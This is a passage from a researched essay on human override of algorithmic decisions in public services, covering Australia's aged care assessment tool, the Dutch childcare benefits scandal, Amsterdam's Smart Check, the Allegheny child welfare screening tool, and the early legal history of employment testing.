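
### Aged care assessors lose their override

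The question of override arises more directly with the Integrated Assessment Tool, which Australia uses to decide how much home care an older person receives. A trained assessor usually visits the person at home and enters the findings into the tool. Using fixed rules, one algorithm then assigns a level of funding and another assigns a priority for receiving it.

Assessors lost the power to change these results on 1 November 2025, when a new home care programme, Support at Home, began. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had made the decision before its 2024–25 budget. Public notice seems to have been poor. Assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the results, according to HelloCare (2026), and Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called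 the outcome a betrayal of the group's intentions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing knew about the issue before the change, since its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an internal email from two weeks earlier headed "Dot points on override".

In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the arrangement by separating the assessor's "subjective" collection of clinical data from the "objective" application of the rules. This is close to the original idea of mechanical objectivity. The rules do treat two people with the same answers alike, but somebody had to decide how much each answer counts, and that decision is as much a matter of judgement as anything the assessor does.

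The government had other reasons for the tool. It says that aged care money is limited and that a standard method shares it more fairly. The health minister, Mark Butler, has pointed out that an earlier royal commission on aged care recommended the assessment system. Speed was another reason, as about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged care single assessment system*. Assessors who had to justify every override would complete fewer visits, though the difference would be small if overrides were rare.

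### How often the tool is wrong

Critics cite results that make no sense to anybody who has met the person. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Scarr raised the case of someone with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support. The disease gets steadily worse and is usually fatal. An assessor can verify it and knows roughly how it will progress, so it is close to one of Meehl's broken legs. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes.

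The 150 bad assessments that Ageing Australia collected show that errors happen, but they give us almost no basis for estimating how often. They would be a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 assessments the government counted in the first half of 2026. The true share of errors could be higher, because Ageing Australia did not take a sample and many families would never have reported a wrong result to it.

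According to expert commentary in Aged Care Insite, the tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. Hypothetically, if each instrument were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 percent of people (0.95 to the power of 11). This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because a small mistake on one instrument may not change the funding level and two mistakes can cancel out. The article also says that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need, and this objection is harder to answer.

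The algorithm's testing is also disputed. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence in the Senate, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. Both accounts could be true, because the department could have tested the questions thoroughly without testing the final algorithm. The Ombudsman, who opened an investigation in April 2026, noted that the trials used earlier versions of the tool and took place under earlier legislation.

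The Ombudsman's report appeared on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes its main finding, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He objected that assessors had no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how the system turned answers into results. The department had published information about the funding algorithm twenty days earlier, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. He did not check whether the clinical results were right or estimate how many were wrong.

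### The Senate votes to restore judgement

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether his reforms were "robo aged care". He replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because it relies on what assessors record (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). His reply is accurate about the input, but the dispute is about what assessors can do after they see the output.

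On 2 July the Senate passed a bill, sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, to restore the override. It would let a qualified assessor change the result where the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used. The governing Labor party voted against the bill, which also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Assessors still lacked the power in late November, when a Senate committee called for immediate legislation, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

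If assessors could override the formula only to raise a person's priority, no older person would lose care because an assessor disliked them. But priority is relative, so moving many people up the queue would make the others wait longer. If assessors recorded each override and the reason for it, the department could see whether this was happening and where its formula was failing.

The government preferred a narrower remedy. On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised a new form of human oversight for disputed results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman had recommended legislation to let the officials who make the final decision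 substitute a different one, but the department only "noted" this.

The value of an escalation route depends largely on who counts as exceptional. The assessor has already met the person and read the evidence, whereas escalation sends the case to somebody further away and adds a delay that a dying applicant may not have time for. Reviewers would also need the power to depart from the rules. Income averaging was unlawful, so Carney could find against it by applying the law. In aged care, the fixed rules are the law, so a reviewer who can only reapply them to the same answers will get the same result.

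### Disability plans and a general law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled Australians' support, has gone through a similar dispute. In 2021 the previous government dropped a plan for compulsory standard assessments, which critics had called "robo-planning", after disability groups and state ministers opposed it. Parliament returned to the idea in 2024 with a law under which the scheme uses a set method to calculate a person's budget from an assessment of their needs. Disability groups worry that officials will have little freedom to correct a budget they can see is wrong.

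In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions across all government services, and a body with power to monitor and audit them. Three years later the Ombudsman found that the aged care department had not complied with either recommendation. The federal government has since begun to act on a general law, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

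The Royal Commission proposed that affected people have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain their automated systems in plain language, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules. These measures would have quickly exposed Robodebt's income averaging. They would help less when a care assessor agrees that a person's result is wrong, because the proposal does not require that anyone be able to change it.

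## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most Robodebt demands went out without any official looking at them. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had staff review the childcare benefit claims that its computer ranked as riskiest, but it didn't tell them a claim's risk score or what had raised it. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

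The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96 percent for low-income households and a third for those with high incomes. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents pay the rest of the bill, known as their own contribution, and must be able to prove that they paid it. Low earners received the largest advances, so they had the most to lose if the office later decided that they had no right to the money.

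### How the model ranked applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran a "risk classification model" every month before sending out payments. Staff had trained the model on applications that earlier checks had found correct or incorrect. The model compared new and changed applications with those examples on several dozen indicators and gave each a score from 0 to 1. According to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the average score was 0.05 and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

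The indicators included income, benefit debts, age, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Indicators counted more the better they had separated correct from incorrect applications in the past. Paying only a small share of the childcare costs often raised a parent's score, because staff had found more errors among parents who paid little. Since that share depends on income, this indicator also singled out poorer families.

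Another indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. The office had included this indicator partly because a criminal group had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. Staff had also found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, who sometimes struggled to apply. The model's examples were labelled only correct or incorrect, so the labels did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority found that the indicator stayed in the childcare model until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*).

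Single parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the thousand highest scores. The ministry thinks this is partly because low earners receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

### What the reviewer knew

Staff said reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, though the number depended on how many reviewers were available. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the reviewer did not know why the system had selected a case. Reviewers compared the application with the legal requirements and, if they found something wrong, asked the parents for documents. In the meantime, the office withheld a new benefit, sometimes for months, or the increase the parents had requested.

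Hiding a score can be sensible because it prevents reviewers from anchoring on it, but these reviewers still knew that the system had picked the file. That gave them grounds for suspicion without any reason they could check. If a reviewer had known that a long journey to the nursery had raised the score, the parent could have resolved the suspicion by explaining that the nursery was next to her workplace. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, and a reviewer could not have told them why the model had selected it.

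The office also fed the reviewers' decisions back into the model as new examples. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or staff failed to record them properly. Such a case could have led the model to rate similar families as risky. The office also added some randomly selected applications, which would have limited this effect but not removed it. In 2021 it tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. This time the reviewer knew why each one had been selected and told the applicant.

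### From a high score to full repayment

The family in this example is partly invented. The amounts come from a case that the country's highest administrative court decided in October 2019, and the other steps follow the office's procedures. The parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30 of it.

| Step | What decided it |
|---|---|
| The parents report more hours of childcare, and the model gives the change a high score | Score |
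| The office holds back the increase and sends the file to a reviewer | Rule that the highest scores go to staff |
| The reviewer doubts the claim and asks for proof of payment | Human choice |
| The parents prove all but €2,174.30, and the office demands the whole €15,937 | Rule, as the office read the law |
| An official marks the parents as fraudsters | Human choice |
| The debt is above €3,000, so the office adds the label "intent or gross negligence" and refuses payment in instalments | Rule, applied without checking |

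The score affected only the first two steps. The all-or-nothing rule then made the debt more than seven times as large as the amount the parents could not explain. The last step was also mechanical, although it involved a judgment about the parents' state of mind. According to Amnesty International, the office used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

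### Why the judges followed the agency

The law required parents to account for the money, but did not specify what should happen if they could account for only part of it. The benefits office decided that such parents had no right to any of it. Parents could appeal to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State). The Council accepted the office's reading from 2011 until 23 October 2019.

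The Council of State (Raad van State) later examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). In the early cases the strict reading had seemed reasonable, because many parents could prove almost nothing. One family could account for only €1,600 of €60,000, and district judges saw strong signs of deliberate abuse. But the Council then applied the same reading to people who had paid nearly everything. In one well-known case, a parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands of euros.

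The Council gave several reasons for following the agency. Parliament had deliberately left out a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. It was also pressing ministers to be tougher on fraud, and the judges were aware of that debate. The agency argued that parents would have no reason to pay their own contribution if the worst they risked was having to repay that amount. The Council also wanted to apply the same rule to everyone. Within the court, some judges and legal staff found it hard to raise their discomfort with the results because colleagues put so much weight on consistency.

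The judges also relied on what the agency told them about the consequences. Whenever they asked how a family would cope, its representatives replied that parents could have a payment plan based on what they could afford, and that the agency would not collect any debt left after 24 months. They said this did not apply to parents guilty of intent or gross negligence. The judges did not see how the agency collected debts in practice, because disputes about collection went to a different court. From 2015 the Council steered about a hundred cases towards settlements, which helped those families but made it easier to leave the rule unchanged.

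*Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) describes a small minority of judges, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, who departed from the rule. The Rotterdam court was already limiting repayments in proportion to the error, and it set out its arguments in a letter that judges from both levels discussed in February 2014. The Council considered the letter, kept its position and never replied.

The Council was explaining its own mistake, so it had an interest in stressing what others hid from it. But it also admitted that it had heard the right argument five years before accepting it, and it apologised to the parents. It could have changed course earlier, because it eventually did so by reinterpreting the same legal provisions. Most legal scholars who have commented think the Council's earlier interpretation was wrong, though a minority still defends it.

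The judges deferred to the agency's reading of the law and its account of the facts, and the risk score played little part. According to the Raad van State, parents did not complain about risk profiling in their appeals, but they could hardly have done so while the agency kept the model secret. The judges' wish for uniformity resembles the ideal of mechanical objectivity. Under Porter's thesis, however, we would expect people in such secure and respected positions to have more confidence in their own judgment.

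### What the investigations found

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. Brenninkmeijer (2021), a former national ombudsman, lists the committee's three reasons for calling it unprecedented: senior officials and politicians took very long to admit what had gone wrong, the tax authority released extremely little information, and the treatment of parents was out of all proportion to the accusations, which were mostly unfounded. The committee also blamed the administrative courts for helping to sustain a harsh practice that the law did not require. Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the Council's judicial division, replied that it was highly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law. Ten months later, the division apologised.

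The data protection authority had reported in July 2020 that the benefits office broke the law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model and using it to look for organised fraud. It judged the last two practices discriminatory. When it first asked about nationality in 2017, the tax authority replied that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that the 2017 answers had been incorrect or incomplete. As with the Ombudsman in Australia, the agency under investigation had given an outside reviewer false assurances.

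A broader parliamentary inquiry into benefits and fraud policy reported in February 2024 that badly made laws had caused much of the misery by placing unrealistic responsibilities on people and leading officials to treat small mistakes as fraud.

### What the score caused and what the rule caused

The all-or-nothing rule is older than the model. The office began to reclaim benefits on a large scale in 2009, and the Council accepted its reading of the law two years before the model first ran. If the model sent reviewers 100 files a month throughout its use, it selected about 8,000 in total. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Both figures are rough because the monthly number varied and some of those parents may not qualify as victims, but the gap suggests many families came under suspicion in other ways.

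One of those ways was through a fraud team called CAF, which followed up tip-offs and often investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published figures comparing the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with those for everyone else, as a ratio where 1 would mean no difference.

| Selection or label | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
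|---|---|---|
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF fraud team | 16.10 | – |
| "Intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The fraud team's selections were even more unequal than the model's. These ratios do not separate the effect of descent from that of income or family size. But they suggest that foreign families would still have come under suspicion far more often if the office had switched off the model and left the choice to its investigators.

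The score influenced which families had to prove their claim, and the rule determined how much they owed if a receipt was missing. Under a proportionate rule, the family in the example would have owed closer to €2,000 than €16,000, but the model would still have discriminated and selected families would still have waited for their money. Random checks under the all-or-nothing rule would still have led to families being ruined, though fewer of them would have been poor or foreign.

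The hunt for fraud explains the reviewers' conduct better than trust in numbers, which is a weak explanation because they never saw the number. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right.

### SyRI, a system the court could not check

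The parents had no chance to challenge the risk model in court, but civil society groups did sue the state over another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI let public bodies combine their records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, and flagged people for possible fraud investigation. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

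The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that it had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators. They did not find that the system's flags were wrong, but without this information they could not check how it worked, whether its safeguards were adequate, or whether it discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where authorities had used it. People flagged by SyRI also might never learn that they had been flagged.

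In the childcare cases, parents had to account for their spending while the office kept its model secret. In the SyRI case, the Hague court made the state bear the consequences of its secrecy. The claimants challenged the legislation as a whole, so they did not need to find someone who had been scored wrongly, and their victory protected even people who had never heard of SyRI.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

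Amsterdam tried to build a system that could withstand this kind of scrutiny. Its Smart Check model ranked new welfare applications to identify which ones deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. When journalists asked for the code and data, the city agreed at once, and they published their results in 2025 (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

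The model used 15 facts about an applicant, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background. It still treated groups differently, because other facts can be related to these characteristics. The results for the first version show why it is hard to say by how much:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
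| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the measures are linked:

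share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

If the model still flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.70 percent of them, about 26 percent of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong. About 40 percent of its flags on Dutch applicants would still be wrong, so the gap on the fourth measure would more than double. Engineers cannot remove this conflict by improving the code, because someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

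The city retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less. In tests on earlier applications, this removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. But when the city piloted the model on real applicants in mid-2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men.

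It also failed at its main task, because the number of investigations rose but each was about as likely as before to find a real problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city had set the cut-off score too low. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cut-off does not explain the new bias. The city abandoned the project in November 2023.

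During the pilot, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. Staff also received training and instructions to guard against automation bias. Their independence mattered both for protecting applicants and for measuring the model's accuracy. The city counted a flag as wrong only when its investigators disagreed with it, so if they had simply confirmed the flags, the model would have seemed more accurate than it was.

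Amsterdam found the problem within months because it had decided in advance what to measure and kept checking after the model went live. The finance ministry concedes that its benefits office regularly evaluated the childcare model's technical performance and financial yield, but did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019, more than six years after it came into use.

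## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Dutch reviewers knew that a computer had picked a family's file, but not why. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also don't know exactly how their computer calculates its risk score, but they know what the caller reported and can look up the family's records. When a technical fault produced wrong scores for well over a year, staff went against many of those scores.

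### From a phone call to an investigation

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call the hotline when they think a child may be in danger. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but most reports concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and staff can choose whether to investigate these. A call screener takes the details, looks up everyone in the household and assesses the risk to the child. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and passes the report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.

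The county's screening tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records, such as earlier hotline reports, time in jail and use of mental health services. It estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. If several children live in the home, staff see only the highest score. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 and was still using it in September 2026, according to the Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

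A review of research by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the rules for extreme scores. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to take no action. Supervisors can override both defaults. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a supervisor must explicitly approve dropping a high-risk report, but not investigating a low-risk one. This makes it easier to override the default when the result is an investigation.

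### Seventeen months of faulty scores

From the tool's launch until December 2017, its database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, since it would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores on purpose. They recalculated the score that staff should have seen for each report and compared it with the score on the screen.

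The data covered 11,802 reports in which staff saw a score and could choose whether to investigate. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

| What staff saw | Was it correct? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
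| Investigation required unless a supervisor agreed otherwise | All such reports | 66% |
| Investigation required unless a supervisor agreed otherwise | Should not have had this label | 57% |

When a family's score was middling, staff were about twice as likely to investigate if the true score was higher. They seem to have been right, because among the families they investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators who recommended opening a case had never seen the score, so they were not simply following it.

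This is good evidence against automation bias in this office, but it doesn't show that staff noticed a fault. They may have relied on the call and the family's records, which would have led them towards the correct score anyway. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score. Without that information, they could correct individual decisions while the fault continued to affect other families.

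The fault was also relatively easy to work around, because most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, and when the tool missed part of a family's history, screeners could still find it in the database. Staff would have had much more trouble with a model that used the right facts but weighted them wrongly.

Staff were also much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Overestimates made little difference to their decisions except at the top of the scale, where they still investigated 57 percent of the families given the mandatory label by mistake. Some of those investigations would have happened anyway, since staff investigated about 45 percent of all reports. Fear of missing a child in danger could explain why staff corrected underestimates more reliably than overestimates, as could the rule that made it harder to drop a high-scoring report.

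The tool did influence staff. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The later rate was about the same even when the fault made the tool display a much lower score than it should have, so the label can't explain the whole increase. Perhaps comparing the score with their own assessment made screeners read the records more carefully, but the data aren't sufficient to confirm this.

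### Why staff disagreed with the score

In July 2021 researchers watched nine call screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them, then reported the visit in two papers. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes several cases in which screeners disagreed with the tool. One family had the maximum score of 20 because of many earlier reports and heavy use of mental health services. The screener wanted to drop the report because the child was already in custody, which made an investigation at home pointless. In another case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no action, but the screener considered the allegation serious and found an earlier one like it.

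These corrections are close to Meehl's broken legs, because the screener could name a fact that the score did not reflect and explain why it mattered. Other corrections depended more on judgment. Nine of the 13 staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had often used public services and too low if they had not. GroupLens' summary of the research, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a screener who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of a particular parent, but an old conviction could still help predict outcomes across thousands of families.

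The tool forecasts whether a court will remove a child within two years, while a screener has to decide whether the child is safe now and whether a visit would help. The forecast may therefore still be right when a screener rejects a high score.

Staff could disagree with the tool, but only within limits. In the early years supervisors could drop a mandatory case if they documented their reasons, and they did so for 21 percent of the children with that label. But some staff felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it, according to the county's review. They had not been told which facts the tool used or how much each counted, so some reran it with slightly different information to find out. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, the other paper on the visit, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) conclude that the tool still caused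 tension after five years.

Staff also had limited time. Kawakami and colleagues saw two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. But by then a screener had already gathered the facts and made a recommendation, and colleagues in neighbouring cubicles often discussed difficult reports. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city spent a similar amount of time on each case, and most did worse than the score when they overrode it. The quality of the information prepared for a decision may matter more than the time spent on it.

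De-Arteaga and colleagues think experience also helped, because these screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less able to work without one. Screeners can also learn only so much from experience, since they do not find out what happened to the families they investigated or left alone.

These staff often disagreed with the tool, and during the fault their disagreement was often useful. Porter's thesis implies that they would defer more than judges, who have higher status and more secure jobs. A profession's low standing may explain why it has to accept a score, but here it did not stop individual members from using what they knew.

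### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues also examined what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone, assuming that every child with a score of at least 15 would be investigated. In their original analysis, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under this rule and 9 points when staff decided. The county then sent them corrected data, which they analysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

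| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison is slightly biased against the tool, because the hypothetical rule would have investigated about 59 percent of these children, while staff investigated only about 47 percent. But a stricter cut-off would not have removed the gap, which would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only children with the mandatory label, about a quarter of the total.

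Staff overrode the tool in both directions for both Black and white families, so they did not achieve the smaller gap by favouring Black families in every case. Many distrusted scores based on a family's contact with public agencies, and Black families had more such contact. Five screeners also said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had not reported the family.

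A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because the risk to children may differ between the groups. The corrected data also reversed the result on accuracy. The tool alone originally seemed more accurate than staff (51.0 versus 46.5 percent), but in the new analysis staff were more accurate (50.4 versus 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

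The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, compares staff who had the tool with staff who did not. It covered 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped design the tool. However, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on another child protection tool, also found that access to a score reduced racial disparities, in that case among low-risk children.

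The tool alone would have widened the racial gap in investigations, but the gap narrowed when staff used the tool. The improvement came mainly from high-risk reports, which staff investigate by default whatever the child's race. Before the tool, staff had been more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child with the same score. The default probably made them more consistent on high-risk reports, while their own judgment limited the effect of the tool's larger disparities on other reports.

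The size of the improvement is less certain. Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change in the gap after the launch, though they used a shorter period and counted children rather than reports. A Stanford evaluation for the county estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32 percent, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) does not mark that result as statistically significant.

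### Scores that staff explained away

Staff who have plenty of information and freedom may also ignore a useful score. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discussed each report and formed a view before looking at a similar score, if a randomised trial had given them access to it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of the teams' discussions of 207 reports.

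Caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with them. They found middling scores useless, and when a score contradicted them they usually blamed the tool. This resembles selective adherence, though they were defending their own assessment of the case rather than a stereotype. A high score changed only two decisions, both towards further action. Looking at the score last protects staff from anchoring on it, but they may then defend the decision they have already made.

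Some of their explanations for disagreeing were also wrong. They assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They knew the family well but did not know how the tool had calculated the score.

### Wisconsin caseworkers and four algorithms

Algorithms can weaken caseworkers' professional judgment even without replacing them, as happened at an agency in Wisconsin. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at the agency, attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. The agency served about 900 families and used four algorithms every day for decisions on matters such as trauma care, the stability of foster placements and the risk of sex trafficking.

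Saxena and colleagues found that relying too heavily on algorithms in the agency's procedures could harm caseworkers' discretion. They argue that such tools focus on a family's deficits and leave out its strengths, as well as the legal limits and scarce services caseworkers face. If caseworkers' main task becomes supplying data for a score, they have no clear way to use knowledge that does not fit the form in the decision. In Allegheny, by contrast, the tool takes its data from existing records, and the screener's knowledge of the call remains a separate source of information.

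Forms can lose important context even when caseworkers fill them in themselves. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 states had adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match what the caseworkers wrote about each family's risk.

To override a score usefully, officials therefore need information that reaches them separately from it. The Allegheny screeners had such information and could act on it. Australia's aged care assessors also have it, but they can no longer change the result.

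### Parents outside the process

The screening process gives parents no chance to see the score, correct the records behind it or dispute the method. Staff outside the screening office never see the score either, so the investigator who visits a family can't explain it to them. A supervisor can reject a score, but critics object that a family's protection then depends on whether a stranger at the hotline happens to doubt the score.

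Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. According to the county's review, participants feared that such tools extend surveillance and reinforce racism. They wanted affected families to have more influence over how agencies use the tools, and some would have preferred to give the money to families. The county replied that many of these concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the concern about racism, but better decisions on average don't help a parent who wants to correct a mistake about their own family.

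Screeners also cannot fully correct for uneven data about families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the argument that agencies already watch some families too closely, and that this unequal attention is built into the algorithm. A family that pays for private therapy appears less often in county records than one that uses public services. The county has pointed out that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 percent of families. It stopped using benefit records in 2018, but the tool still uses many other public records.

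The county uses the score only to help decide whether to begin an investigation. The investigator speaks to the family and forms an independent view, and only a court can order a child's removal. But an investigation can itself be frightening and intrusive, and parents cannot undo it by later proving that the score was wrong.

Letting parents challenge their records could also catch errors that staff tend to miss. During the fault, staff were good at catching scores that were too low but worse at recognising scores that were too high. Parents have strong reason to dispute a score that is too high, though little reason to complain about one that is too low.

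## Test scores and automated screening in hiring

Parents in Allegheny County never see the score that helps decide whether an investigator visits them, and job applicants often don't know that a score exists. Yet American employers have had to defend their tests in court for more than fifty years. The law lets people challenge a test that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended it to.

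### From the manager's impression to the test

Employers argued that standardised tests were fairer than a manager's impression, because every applicant answered the same questions and a clerk could mark the answers without meeting the applicants. Congress partly accepted this argument. While Congress was debating the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an examiner in Illinois ordered the electronics company Motorola to stop using a general ability test that a Black applicant had challenged. Senators feared that the new law would ban such tests, so they added a clause allowing "professionally developed" tests, provided that employers did not design or use them to discriminate.

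The Duke Power Company in North Carolina had employed Black workers at its Dan River plant only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the other departments. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company began to require new employees in those other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. The North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power* notes that the tests did not measure whether someone could learn or do a particular job at the company.

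Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that employers could use such tests only if they were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance" (quoted in Martin). The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a requirement that kept out Black workers and had no significant relation to the work was unlawful even if the employer had good intentions.

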